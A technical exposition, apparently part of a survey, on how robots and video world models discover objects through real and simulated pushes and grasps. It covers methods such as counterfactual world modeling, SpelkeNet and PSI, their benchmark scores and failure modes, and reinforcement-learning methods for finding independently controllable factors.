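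The robots made 437,000 successful grasps on about 500 objects. To test the trained model, Jang and colleagues subtracted the embeddings of two bin pictures and looked for the held-object picture with the closest embedding. That picture showed the right object 89% of the time for objects from the training set and 88% for new ones. In simulation, with only 44 training objects, the figure for new objects was 64%, so the variety of training objects seems to matter.

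The embedding can also be used to locate an object in the bin by finding the region of the scene that best matches it. For new objects, the best match lay on the right object 81% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar network trained on labelled web images. A real robot given a picture of an object fetched it in 80.8% of trials with training objects and 62.9% with new ones.

These tests check only the best-matching point, so they do not show whether the network can outline the mug. Jang and colleagues assume that a grasp removes either one or more whole objects or nothing. If a robot always lifts a jar with its lid on, the network can satisfy the equation equally well by representing the jar and lid as one object.

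### Correcting a network that people have trained

Eitel, Hauff and Burgard (2019), in *Self-supervised Transfer Learning for Instance Segmentation through Physical Interaction*, used pushes, which also work on objects that a gripper cannot hold. They computed the optical flow between the images before and after each push, discarded any flow on the tabletop and grouped the rest into segments. They kept only the segment at the point where the robot had started its push, which a passive observer would not know. Without this information, AP at IoU 0.5 fell from 76.8 to 73.7.

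Pathak and colleagues had trained their network without human labels, whereas Eitel and colleagues started from DeepMask and continued its training on about 1,500 images from 2,300 pushes. Each image showed several objects, but the push supplied a mask for only one of them, and ordinary training would treat the others as background. They therefore skipped any place that the robot's data labeled "background" but where DeepMask already assigned a probability above 50% to an object.

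They also tried co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side. Each network selects the examples that best fit its current predictions and passes them to the other, so the worst-fitting examples drop out. The test images showed 16 new objects in varying amounts of clutter.

| Further training of DeepMask | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 58.1 |
| Robot's labels, uncorrected | 72.9 | 50.0 |
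| Robot's labels, skipping likely unlabelled objects | 80.0 | 57.1 |
| Robot's labels, with co-teaching | 80.9 | 64.8 |
| 300 images labelled by a person | 84.7 | 66.0 |

Uncorrected labels made the network worse at the stricter threshold. Even with the best correction, it performed slightly worse than the network trained on 300 hand-labelled images, so the main advantage of the robot's labels is that they take little human effort to produce.

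DeepMask has one part that predicts whether an image patch contains an object and another that predicts the object's mask. Eitel and colleagues retrained only the first part. Retraining both lowered AP at IoU 0.75 from 54.7 to 45.1. The network learned where to expect objects from the robot's data, but its ability to outline them still came from human-labeled masks.

### Waiting twenty pushes before deciding

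A label based on a single action is wrong whenever two objects happen to move together. *Self-Supervised Unseen Object Instance Segmentation via Long-Term Robot Interaction* (Lu, Khargonkar and colleagues, 2023) waits for more than one action before assigning labels. The robot pushed five pieces of toy food, initially packed close together, about 20 times per scene. After each push, MSMFormer, the network that RISeg also started from, produced rough masks.

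A program then worked backwards from the last image, where the objects had probably been separated. It used optical flow to carry each mask over to the neighbouring image and compared it with the masks there. It did this in both directions and took the lower of the two IoUs as the match score. If a mask covers both a corn cob and a salt bottle, and a push separates them, the mask no longer matches either one well, and the score would be about 0.5 if the objects were the same size. A mask that still matches after a push probably covers a single object.

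For each object, the program chose the mask best supported by the pushes. A video segmentation program then tracked the object from that image through the whole sequence, including back to the first image, where it was still touching its neighbours. The fifteenth push can therefore correct a label in an image taken before the first push.

Suppose a push has a 30% chance of dragging a neighbouring object along. If five pushes differ enough to count as independent, the chance that all of them move the pair together is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%.

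Lu and colleagues trained MSMFormer further on 321 such images from 15 scenes. In new scenes of the same kind, the colour-only version correctly segmented 92.2% of objects, up from 61.6%, by the same 75% threshold as in the RISeg tests. The version that also uses depth improved from 80.7% to 88.0%. The gains only partly carried over to other settings. On a public set of 2,390 images of cluttered indoor scenes, the colour version's average F-measure rose from 66.3% to 80.6%, but the depth version's barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.3%.

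The robot succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it in a bin using the further-trained network, compared with 17 using the original. Ten of the fifteen extra successes came from two arrangements in which the original network's masks were so wrong that the robot never got as far as a grasp.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Whether more grasps would close the gap that Pathak and colleagues found depends on the kind of error in the labels. Consider a cup on a saucer, and let $p$ be the fraction of the cup's training masks that include a given pixel of the saucer. Under ordinary training, the network's output for that pixel settles near $p$, and the network counts the pixel as part of the cup if the output exceeds 0.5. After $n$ grasps, the observed fraction typically differs from $p$ by about

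$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the saucer comes along with the cup in 20% of grasps, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.13 after ten grasps and 0.013 after a thousand, so after a thousand grasps the network reliably leaves the saucer out of the cup's mask. If the saucer comes along in 70% of grasps, a thousand grasps only strengthen the network's prediction that the cup and saucer are one object.

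Shadows and slips mostly cause harmless errors, because the errors fall in different places each time. Things that the robot always moves together cause harmful ones. The glued cube is an extreme case, with $p = 1$, and no number of pushes will separate it from the table. The robust set loss and co-teaching do not help here, since both favour the pattern that most examples share, which in this case is the mistake. Co-teaching could even do harm, because a rare grasp that lifts the cup alone would fit the network's predictions badly and be among the first examples discarded.

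A gripper moves with every object it holds, so motion alone cannot separate the two, however many held objects the robot photographs. In *Robot-Supervised Learning for Object Segmentation*, Florence, Corso and Griffin (2019) therefore had the robot first photograph its empty gripper in many poses and train a network to recognise it. When the robot then held an object, a program used depth and the robot's joint positions to find the gripper and object together, and removed the part that the network recognised as gripper. Training on the resulting masks raised average precision (AP) from 38.1 to 49.8 on images of the same objects in their surroundings.

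Labelling two things as one is sometimes correct, as with the basket of apples. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) gives the example of a household robot clearing a table. The robot should expect a plate and its contents to move together, but a napkin lying on the plate is a separate object.

The other systematic error affects objects the robot cannot pick up. Pathak and colleagues' loop treats a failed grasp as evidence of background. If a pan is too heavy for the arm, every grasp fails, and the network learns to treat the pan as part of the table. The network then stops proposing the pan as an object, so the robot stops trying to lift it and the error can't be corrected. Eitel and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every object on the table to be movable.

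An experiment with video suggests how much missing labels can harm a model. In *Seeing as Humans Do*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21 million masks of moving objects from about 10,000 hours of footage. Most objects in any frame are still, so they get no mask. When the researchers trained a network on a tenth of the footage with an ordinary loss, it learned to treat these unlabelled objects as background, and its average recall, a measure of how many labelled objects it finds, was only 3.8%.

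A different loss raised this to 28.3%. It trains the network to predict which other patches belong with a given patch inside a known mask. The network never has to classify the rest of the image as background, so it can later group things by appearance even if they have never moved, such as roof tiles. With all the footage and a final stage of training on still images, Jian and colleagues' system averaged 42.1% recall over seven test sets, the same as the original SAM. SAM did better on whole objects but worse on parts.

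A better loss can therefore make up for many missing labels. It helps less when a label treats two objects as one, because the training data then contain an error. To correct it, the robot needs an action that separates the objects, or other evidence that there are two.

### Robots that start with a trained segmenter

Robot systems from 2025 and 2026 mostly start with a segmenter that someone else has trained. *ZISVFM* (2025), which uses SAM for a robot's object segmentation, reports that SAM learned from 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. At three grasps a minute and one mask per grasp, one robot would need about 700 years to collect as many. *SAM2Grasp* (2025) uses SAM's successor, SAM 2, unchanged as the core of its grasp controller. In *RoboAuto* (2026), a robot uses SAM 3 and depth cameras to locate and measure objects, then revises its estimates if an action has an unexpected result.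 Some robots still produce their own training labels, but not necessarily by touch. The robot in *Instance-Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robotic Semantic Segmentation* (2026) makes its labels by combining views from several positions with masks from SAM 2.

Such systems often use interaction to uncover what the camera cannot see. In *Zero-shot Interactive Perception*, Sripada, Guerin and Ghalamzan (2026) ask a robot questions such as "What is under the eraser?" A pretrained segmenter outlines the eraser, and a vision-language model chooses a push or a grasp, then checks whether the new image shows the answer. The robot tried each of eight tasks ten times and succeeded in 2 to 10 of those trials, depending on the task.

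A pretrained segmenter can still draw boundaries in the wrong places for a robot. In *Flow as Flow* (2026), SAM 3 returned the whole visible arm when prompted for the "end-effector", the gripper or tool at the end of a robot's arm. The researchers solved this by labelling 300 images by hand and training a more specialised model on them. Turning the wrist would also have revealed a boundary between the gripper and the forearm.

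*MotionBits* (Qian, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite fault on objects made of red and blue blocks glued together, which SAM split into several pieces. The researchers' own program watched a video of a robot handling the objects, grouped the points that shared a spatial twist and used SAM 2 only to sharpen the outlines. A robot then tried to stack the objects into a tower, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts with the motion-based masks and in none with SAM's. The comparison used the original SAM, but a newer still-image model could not detect the glue either.

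Touch also gives a robot information that an object's outline does not contain. *PhysVLMM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a robot's map of a home that records how each door and drawer responds to a pull, and proves that the robot cannot determine this response by watching the part move. After each pull, the robot also updates its estimates for similar-looking parts it has not touched. On real doors and drawers from 18 homes, this reduced the error in the predicted force for untouched parts from 56% to 42%.

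## Finding movable objects by imagined pushes in video models

A robot can spend weeks grasping things to collect its own labels, or it can use a segmenter trained on outlines that people drew. Another source is ordinary video, which shows people, animals, wind and machines moving millions of things and takes up no robot time. Since 2023, a group at Stanford University has trained models to predict video, then used them to simulate a push at one point in a still photograph and estimate what else would move.

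### Asking a video model what would move

Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) introduced the method, counterfactual world modeling (CWM), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*. They trained a neural network on pairs of video frames a fraction of a second apart. The network receives the whole first frame but only about 1% of the second, as a few small square patches, and has to fill in the rest. Over a quarter of a second, most changes in a scene are small shifts of parts of the picture, so the network can do well by copying the first frame and shifting the right parts by the right amount. The first frame shows what everything looks like, but only the patches from the second show how things moved. If one of them shows a horse's ear slightly further left than before, the rest of the horse and its rider have probably moved left too.

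To segment a photograph, Bear and colleagues give the trained network a fake second frame that is blank except for one patch, copied from the photograph and pasted a short distance from where it was. The network completes the frame as if that part of the scene had moved. If the patch came from a coffee cup, a good completion shows the whole cup in its new place and the table where the cup used to be. A program then computes the optical flow between the photograph and the completed frame and counts every pixel with some flow as part of the cup.

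The goal is to find a Spelke object, which Bear and colleagues define as physical stuff that "moves together during commonplace physical interactions".

Moving a single patch often gives a poor result. The network may treat the movement as a sign that the camera turned and shift the entire picture, so Bear and colleagues trained a second version that also receives the camera's movement, which they can set to zero. Moving one object may also push its neighbour, so they add a "stop" patch that holds the neighbour in place. Another problem is that cups usually move because a hand moves them, and the photograph may not contain a hand. Bear and colleagues point out that such problems get worse as the model gets more accurate, because an accurate model will not readily predict that a cup moves alone.

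The method still worked fairly well. *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) reports that its segments of ordinary photographs were nearly as good as those of CutLER, then a leading method for segmenting images without human labels.

### Why one averaged future blurs the answer

CWM makes a single prediction, and its training penalises the squared error of each pixel. If $X$ is the frame that actually follows, the best single guess under this penalty is the average of all the frames that might follow:

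$$\arg\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|X - x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[X].$$

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, illustrate the problem this causes with a person's hand. If the hand moves to the right, the person may be waving with a still body or stepping sideways. If both are equally likely, the average frame shows a half-transparent torso in the old place and another in the new one. No real video looks like this, and a program for computing flow cannot handle it. On cluttered photographs, the flow spreads over the surroundings and CWM merges nearby objects.

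SpelkeNet, the model Venkatesh and colleagues built, predicts a probability distribution and draws samples from it. One sample shows a wave and the next a step, and both are sharp. The motions are then averaged across samples. The hand moves in every sample and the torso in half of them, which gives a usable estimate of how closely the two are tied, unlike a blurred image of a double torso.

SpelkeNet also changes how the researcher specifies the motion. A pasted patch keeps its old lighting and may look wrong in its new place. SpelkeNet instead takes a flow vector, an arrow showing how one point of the image moves. Imposing this small movement is called a virtual poke, and the model then predicts what else would move. SpelkeNet turns each small patch of image or flow into a token, much as a language model does with pieces of text, and predicts the tokens one at a time in any order. To poke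 the scene, the researcher adds one flow token to the sequence, and the model predicts the rest.

*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) describes PSI, a general framework that likewise replaces CWM's averaged prediction with a full distribution. The June 2026 paper *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* applies PSI to objects. The paper's largest model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3 million video clips to predict appearance and flow, given the camera's movement and any part of the appearance or flow.

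That paper's comparisons give a rough idea of what each change contributed. On SpelkeBench, a test of movable objects, CWM had a mean IoU of 0.481. (One table in the paper gives CWM 0.334, which the main table lists as another model's score.) A version of PSI without flow tokens, which the researchers poked with pasted patches as in CWM, scored 0.576, and the full PSI scored 0.681. The gain from CWM to PSI without flow tokens combines the effects of sampling, a different architecture and a different training set, while the further gain with the full PSI isolates the effect of using flow more cleanly.

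### From a poke to a mask

SpelkeNet and PSI find objects in the same way:

1. **Map where motion is likely.** For each place in the image, the model gives a probability to every possible flow. The probabilities of all flows above a certain size add up to the probability that this place moves. Cups and chairs tend to score high, floors and walls low. If a user has already clicked on an object, the program can skip this step.
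2. **Fix the camera.** A token for zero camera movement tells the model that any motion must come from the scene.
3. **Poke.** The program picks a point and imposes a flow vector on it.
4. **Sample the rest.** The model draws a flow for each remaining patch, taking into account the patches it has already drawn.
5. **Repeat and average.** The program pokes the same point in several directions and measures how well the motion elsewhere agrees with the poke.
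6. **Threshold.** Pixels with a high enough average form the mask.

The score for a pixel $u$ after $N$ pokes is

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j \cdot \hat{f}_j(u),$$

where $v_j$ is the $j$-th poke and $\hat{f}_j(u)$ is the flow that the model sampled at $u$ in response. The dot product is positive if the pixel moves in the direction of the poke, zero if it stays still or moves at right angles, and negative if it moves the opposite way.

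Suppose the program pokes a mug by 10 pixels to the right, left, up and down, and the mug moves 10, 9, 8 and 9 pixels in those directions. A spoon lies just to the right of the mug, so the rightward poke pushes the mug into the spoon and shifts the spoon by 8 pixels. The other pokes don't move the spoon. In the background, a dog walks 6 pixels to the right in every sample, regardless of how the mug moves. The table gives the dot products.

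| | Poke right | Poke left | Poke up | Poke down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Spoon | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Dog | 60 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tabletop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program sets the threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the values into two groups so that each is as uniform as possible. If the four regions are of similar size, the mask from the first poke alone would contain the mug, the spoon and the dog, but not the tabletop. After four pokes, the mask contains only the mug. PSI produces stray motion like the dog's, and its developers report that averaging suppresses it because stray motion rarely follows the direction of the poke.

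Using more pokes improved the masks, raising mean IoU on SpelkeBench from 0.587 with one poke to 0.642 with four and 0.679 with eight. Drawing eight samples from a single poke gave only 0.645, so poking in different directions adds information beyond repeated sampling, as with real pushes. Sampling the patches in sequence gave 0.67, against 0.64 for predicting them all at once. Sequential sampling lets the predicted motion of a forearm depend on the motion already sampled for the hand.

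The formula handles rotation badly. If a poke at one end of a pen makes it spin, the far end moves backwards and gets a negative score, although the pen is one rigid body. Grouping by spatial twist would treat the pen as one object.

To find every object in a photograph without a user's click, the program simulates pushes at many of the places where motion is likely. It records how each pixel moves in each sample, measures how closely the movements of every pair of pixels match, and uses these measurements to divide the image into clusters.

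### SpelkeBench and its scores

Common collections of segmented photographs include sky, walls and parts of surface patterns, which don't help test whether a program finds movable things. Venkatesh and colleagues built SpelkeBench to test this. They started from EntitySeg, a set of internet photographs outlined by people, and removed every region that counts as "stuff", such as sky or ground. They then removed by hand things that are "functionally immovable in real-world settings", such as kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures. From what was left they chose 500 varied images. They added 50 images from OpenX, a collection of robot recordings, and drew those outlines themselves.

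These masks record what people judged to be movable from a photograph, without pushing anything, so a cube glued to a table would count as a separate object if the glue didn't show. The filter is also based on ordinary abilities, since a plumber can remove a sink that most people can't.

The test mainly compared PSI with SAM 2, which learned from human-checked masks. In the first version of the task, the program receives a point on an object and returns one mask. In the second, it has to find all the objects unaided. Recall is the share of reference objects that the program finds, precision is the share of its masks that match one, and F1 combines the two. Each score is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99.

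| Task | Measure | PSI | SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a point | Mean IoU | 0.681 | 0.623 |
| With a point | Recall | 0.541 | 0.482 |
| Without a prompt | Mean IoU | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Without a prompt | Recall | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Without a prompt | Precision | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Without a prompt | F1 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

When prompted with a point, PSI leads by 0.058 in mean IoU, well outside the margin of error (95% confidence interval 0.038 to 0.077). SpelkeNet had already reached the same score a year earlier. PSI scored 0.617 with 100 million parameters, 0.672 with 1 billion and 0.680 with 7 billion, so increasing its size helped less beyond 1 billion.

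The results without a prompt suggest that PSI does better than SAM 2 on clicks because SAM 2 can outline most movable objects but does not indicate which of its outlines these are. A click on a printed T-shirt could mean the print, the shirt or the person, so SAM 2 offers several masks, and the researchers scored the one with the highest confidence score. When SAM 2 instead returns all its masks for the whole picture, one of them usually fits the object well, and SAM 2 beats PSI on recall and mean IoU. But roughly nine in ten of its masks match nothing in SpelkeBench. Some of the masks counted as wrong will be of sinks and signs, which SAM 2 had no instruction to leave out.

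PSI's F1 is only 0.02 higher than that of ProMerge, which also learns without human masks, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 comparison includes SAM 3.

A model can learn to produce useful masks from a fairly small video collection. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model like CWM trained on 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 young children. On SpelkeBench it did about as well as segmenters trained on a large set of outlines drawn by people, and slightly worse than SAM 2. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child performed similarly on most tasks. These models still predict one averaged future, and Aw and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions blur when the outcome is uncertain.

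### Drawers and shadows

A poke can also pick out part of an object, such as a drawer in a cabinet. Drag-A-Move tests this on synthetic images of furniture. PSI had the highest mean IoU, 0.410, among models without special training for this task. In *What If*, Baumann, Stracke and colleagues at LMU Munich (2025) trained the Flow Poke Transformer on web video. It scored 0.287, which rose to 0.572 after further training on Drag-A-Move's own images.

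Baumann and colleagues decide what belongs together by a different rule. Their model predicts a distribution of motion for each point $u$, once with the poke and once without it, and a program measures how far the two differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(f_u \mid \text{poke}, \text{image})\;\|\;p(f_u \mid \text{image})\big).$$

The result is zero if the poke makes no difference to $u$. This rule would include the far end of the spinning pen, since moving backward is still a response. It would also include a point that the poke makes more certain to stay still. On Drag-A-Move, the rule worked much better than thresholding the size of the motion, which scored 0.415 with the same specially trained model.

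The Munich model sometimes predicts that an object's shadow will move with it. Baumann and colleagues list this as a failure, although the prediction is often true. A shadow follows its object in every direction, so poking the object repeatedly will not distinguish the two. Pushing the shadow would not move the object, but a method that pokes only the object will miss this difference.

### What a virtual poke predicts

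Aw and colleagues call their procedure "approximate causal inference", with moved patches as a cheap substitute for actions. How good the approximation is depends on why things moved together in the training videos. For a poke $v$ at point $p$, a model such as PSI estimates the flow at another point $u$ as

$$P(f_u \mid f_p = v,\ \text{image},\ \text{camera still}),$$

whereas a robot that is about to move $p$ needs

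$$P(f_u \mid do(f_p = v),\ \text{image},\ \text{camera still}).$$

The two agree if nothing outside the image influences both motions and if the motion at $u$ does not cause the motion at $p$. The rim and base of a cup nearly meet these conditions, because whatever moves one moves the other through the cup. Cars in traffic do not meet them, because the same green light sets them all going. Baumann and colleagues show their model predicting that such cars will probably move together. This is correct as a forecast, but pushing one car would not move the next.

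The camera token removes the most widespread common cause, camera movement, but other common causes have no token. For the two suitcases on the conveyor belt, suppose that the belt is running in nine out of ten videos where a suitcase moves forwards along a belt. When the first suitcase is poked forwards, the model then predicts a 0.9 probability that the second will move, although a real tug on the first would not move the second.

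Poking in several directions helps here, because the belt doesn't carry suitcases sideways or backwards. If the second suitcase responds to only one of four pokes, its average score is about 0.9/4, or 0.23, of the first one's, and it will probably fall below the threshold. This fails if the common cause can act in any direction. If a waiter carries a cup in one hand and a jug in the other, they move together wherever the waiter walks, so a model could group them until it has seen enough examples of waiters pouring.

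A model can also get the direction of influence wrong. In Baumann and colleagues' example of a paw lying on a person's hand, pushing the paw down must also move the hand down, but if the hand goes down, the paw may follow or stay. Their model correctly predicts one likely outcome in the first case and two in the second. If a book on a tray moves, however, that is good evidence that the tray is moving, but pushing the book by hand may leave the tray still. A virtual poke on the book doesn't specify whether a hand pushed it or the tray carried it.

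Venkatesh and colleagues found that poking the bottom object in a stack produces a mask that includes everything it supports, because those objects move with it. PSI's developers use this effect to take stacks apart in simulated pictures, always removing the object whose motion would disturb the others least. Masks from different pokes can therefore overlap. For example, poking a napkin might select only the napkin, while poking the plate beneath it selects both.

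Finally, a virtual poke specifies a movement but not the force needed to produce it. If the program imposes motion on the glued cube, the model will probably predict that the cube slides off alone, because most cubes on tables in videos are loose. A real arm pushing the same cube would stop. A virtual poke also moves a piano as easily as a stool.

Only the map of likely motion could show that an object will not move, and this map reflects how often similar objects move on video. PSI's training data combined existing datasets, including robot recordings, with internet videos of sports, physical activities and product reviews, from which clips with too little motion were removed. An object that people seldom move on camera, such as a manhole cover, may therefore appear fixed on the map even though a worker with a hook can lift it.

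### Checks against objects that really moved

The SpelkeNet and PSI papers report no trial in which a robot pushed the photographed objects to check the predicted masks. The nearest check is an image-editing test, 3DEditBench, which has 100 real photographs, each with a chosen object, a movement in three dimensions and a picture of the true result. An editing program uses a mask to select what to move. With PSI as the editor, the moved object overlapped its true position with an IoU of 0.776 using PSI's masks and 0.633 using SAM 2's. PSI's masks also gave better results in three other editing programs. This is better evidence than agreement with human outlines, because a mask that covers only the label on a bottle leaves the rest of the bottle behind. But the benchmark's makers chose the objects and the movements, so it cannot reveal that an object would stay put when pushed or that a neighbouring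 object would unexpectedly move with it.

Aw and colleagues tested their model on scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pushing one into another or moving the lower of two stacked objects. The model received the first frame and the hand's final position, and predicted the rest. It scored close to 100% in almost every category, but by a lenient standard that only required the prediction to be closer to the true outcome than the unchanged first frame was. The test also does not cover weight, because the hand moves the objects however heavy they are.

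*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction more strictly. It describes a movement in words, such as shifting a chair by a certain distance, and compares the predicted flow with the exact flow from a simulator. A prediction counts as correct if its error is at most 40% of the true movement. Ψ-0.6, a model from the PSI line, got 52.1% right, and 61.7% after training on other simulated scenes. A chain of separate programs for finding objects, outlining them and estimating depth got 50.8%, even with extra information about the camera. Each example moves one object in a straight line, so FlowBench does not test whether a model can predict what else would follow from the movement.

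Drawing the outcome first did not help Ψ-0.6 answer questions about it. In simulated scenes, it answered 50.7% correctly after drawing the outcome and 55.7% without drawing it, partly because the drawn frames lost details such as the coloured dots that marked the objects. Liu and colleagues also wrote questions about real scenes, using recorded robot videos to determine where each object ended up. A version of Ψ-0.6 trained to answer directly got 51.4% of these right. Chance was 37.6%, and people scored 77.2% on a sample. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, scored 89.9% on half of the questions. These questions are about distances and which objects hide others, so the scores do not show whether any of the models would group the right things together.

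Robots have so far relied on real motion. Qian and colleagues used their segmentation of observed motion to help a robot open a cabinet drawer and handle a water bottle. A robot could still use imagined pushes to choose where to make a real one, for instance on two touching things that move together in only half of the sampled futures. This search would miss the glued cube, because almost every sampled future would show it sliding free.

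## Learning which parts of the world an agent can control separately

Robots that push things and video models that simulate pushes both find an object as a region of an image. We can also divide up a scene by describing it with a short list of numbers, such as the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp, and finding out which of them an agent can change separately. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses them, to earn more reward. The reward usually comes from a task, but *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) describes an agent rewarded for gaining separate control over parts of its surroundings.

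The agent learns features and policies in pairs. A feature is a number the agent computes from what it sees, and its paired policy should change that number while changing the other features as little as possible. An aspect of the world is a controllable factor if such a policy exists for it. For example, the position of a cup is a controllable factor if the agent can move the cup without disturbing anything else. The light in a room with a switch is another.

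### The selectivity score

A neural network called an encoder turns the image $s$ into $K$ features, $f_1(s)$ to $f_K(s)$. Each feature $f_k$ has its own policy $\pi_k$, which gives a probability to every action. When the agent takes action $a$, the image changes from $s$ to $s'$, and feature $k$ changes by $\Delta_k = f_k(s') - f_k(s)$. The selectivity of feature $k$ is the change in that feature divided by the summed change in all features:

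$$\text{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{|\Delta_k|}{|\Delta_1| + \dots + |\Delta_K|}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ averages over the results that the action may have. If only feature $k$ changes, it scores 1. If four features change by the same amount, each scores 0.25.

The features should also describe the whole scene, so the researchers add a decoder $g$, a second network that tries to redraw the image from the features. An encoder and decoder trained in this way make up an autoencoder. Training minimises

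$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\|s - g(f(s))\|^2\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\text{sel}(s,a,k)\Big].$$

The left term is the error in the redrawn image, and the right term is the expected selectivity of each policy for its feature. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each training step first adjusts the encoder and decoder to redraw the image better, then adjusts the encoder and policies to raise selectivity.

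Redrawing the image would not by itself separate the features, because the decoder can redraw it equally well whether the network stores a square's position as $(x, y)$ or as $(x+y, x-y)$. Selectivity favours $(x, y)$ if the agent's actions move the square along rows and columns, but would favour $(x+y, x-y)$ if the agent could move it only diagonally.

### One unit or two

Suppose two blocks on a rail are glued together, and a push moves them 6 centimetres. If the features are the blocks' two positions, each changes by 6, so each scores 6/12, or 0.5. If the features are instead the blocks' midpoint and the difference between their positions, the midpoint changes by 6 and the difference by 0, so the midpoint scores 6/6, or 1.

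Without the glue, pushing the left block changes its position but not the right block's, so the left position scores 1. The midpoint moves by 3 and the difference changes by 6, so they score 3/9 and 6/9.

| Features | Glued blocks | Free blocks, left one pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Left position, right position | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Midpoint, difference | 1, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |

The right block's position also scores 1 under a policy that pushes that block. Two features can therefore reach a perfect score when the blocks are free, but only one can when they are glued together. In this sense, the same formula yields two units or one, depending on what the agent's actions can do.

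The training objective adds these scores up, which makes it less decisive than they suggest. For free blocks, the separate positions total 2 and the midpoint and difference total 1, so training favours the separate positions. For glued blocks, both descriptions total 1, and the tie breaks only if something discourages unnecessary features. The decoder doesn't need the difference, because it never changes, and a network with room for only one feature would have to store the position of the pair. *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, added up the logarithms of the scores instead. This works worse for glued blocks, because a feature that never changes scores 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Two scores of 0.5 would then beat a 1 and a 0, and the network would describe the glued pair as two things.

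The result also depends on the agent's body. A two-armed robot might be able to move the two free blocks only by equal distances, in either the same direction or opposite directions. Every action then changes both positions by the same amount, so each position scores 0.5, while the midpoint and the difference between the positions can each reach 1. For this robot, the controllable factors are the pair's location and spacing, even though the blocks aren't glued together.

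### Squares, digits and a maze

The simplest test used a grid of 12 by 12 pixels containing a 2 by 2 square, which the agent could move up, down, left or right. Its measure of selectivity counted only increases in a feature, so moving left and moving right required different features. Two of the network's four features came to track the square's horizontal position, and the other two its vertical position. An ordinary autoencoder also reconstructed the images well but did not learn the two coordinates as separate features. The method still worked when up to half of the agent's actions failed or were replaced by random ones.

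In another test, the grid held two handwritten digits, one odd and one even, and the agent had four actions for moving each. The researchers trained on selectivity alone, without the decoder. Learning was slower, but each of the four coordinates had at least one feature that tracked it almost linearly.

They also used MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, in which the agent was a red circle that could move around obstacles. To make the task harder, they added a duplicate of the "up" action and an action that moved the circle down and left at once. The agent learned four kinds of change, one for each direction. It treated both "up" actions as the same and did not learn a separate kind of change for the diagonal, which it could already describe as down plus left.

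Most objects take more than one action to control. To switch on a lamp, an agent first has to walk to the switch. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to three-step policies. One learned policy apparently walked to a switch and toggled it repeatedly. But training was unstable, and the agent often found only some of the changes it could have made. Thomas and colleagues suspected that requiring strict separation between features was part of the cause.

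*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) also shows how the factors follow from the agent's actions. An agent that can step in four directions on a grid needs two factors, its row and its column. If it has to turn before it can walk in another direction, it needs a third factor, its heading.

These methods recover coordinates but don't group them by object. In the test with two digits, the network ends up with four numbers, and the selectivity formula doesn't indicate which two belong to the same digit. The odd digit's $x$ is as separate from that digit's $y$ as from the even digit's $y$. By contrast, grouping points by their motion finds which points make up a body but doesn't describe the body's state.

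This is an instance of the binding problem, the question of how a brain or a network tracks which properties belong together. A list of red, blue, circle and square could describe a red circle and a blue square, or a blue circle and a red square. With a fixed pair of digits, a person can tell which feature belongs to which digit. This no longer works if the number of objects varies, because feature 3 may refer to a cup in one scene and to nothing in the next. One could group features by the pixels they affect, since changing either $x$ or $y$ redraws the same digit, but the 2017 method doesn't do this.

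### What the agent needs to know but cannot move

A driver cannot change a traffic light but has to know its colour. Training for selectivity does not reward the network for representing the light and can penalize it for doing so. Suppose an action changes a car's position by 1, and the light has its own feature that flips by 1 on half of the steps. When the light flips, the car's selectivity score falls to 0.5, so it averages 0.75. Dropping the light's feature raises the average to 1. Training the decoder to redraw the image favours keeping the light, but a small light covers few pixels, so omitting it adds little error.

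Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues avoid penalising the car in this way by comparing each action with doing nothing. Their example is a lamp with one switch for power and one for colour, which may also flicker on its own. Write $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$, and $a_0$ for doing nothing. If the action affects only factor $j$, then

$$\log \frac{T(s' \mid s, a)}{T(s' \mid s, a_0)} = \log \frac{T_j(s'_j \mid s, a)}{T_j(s'_j \mid s, a_0)},$$

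because every other factor has the same probability with and without the action and cancels out. They also prove an identifiability theorem: under certain assumptions, the data fix the controllable factors up to harmless relabelling and rescaling.

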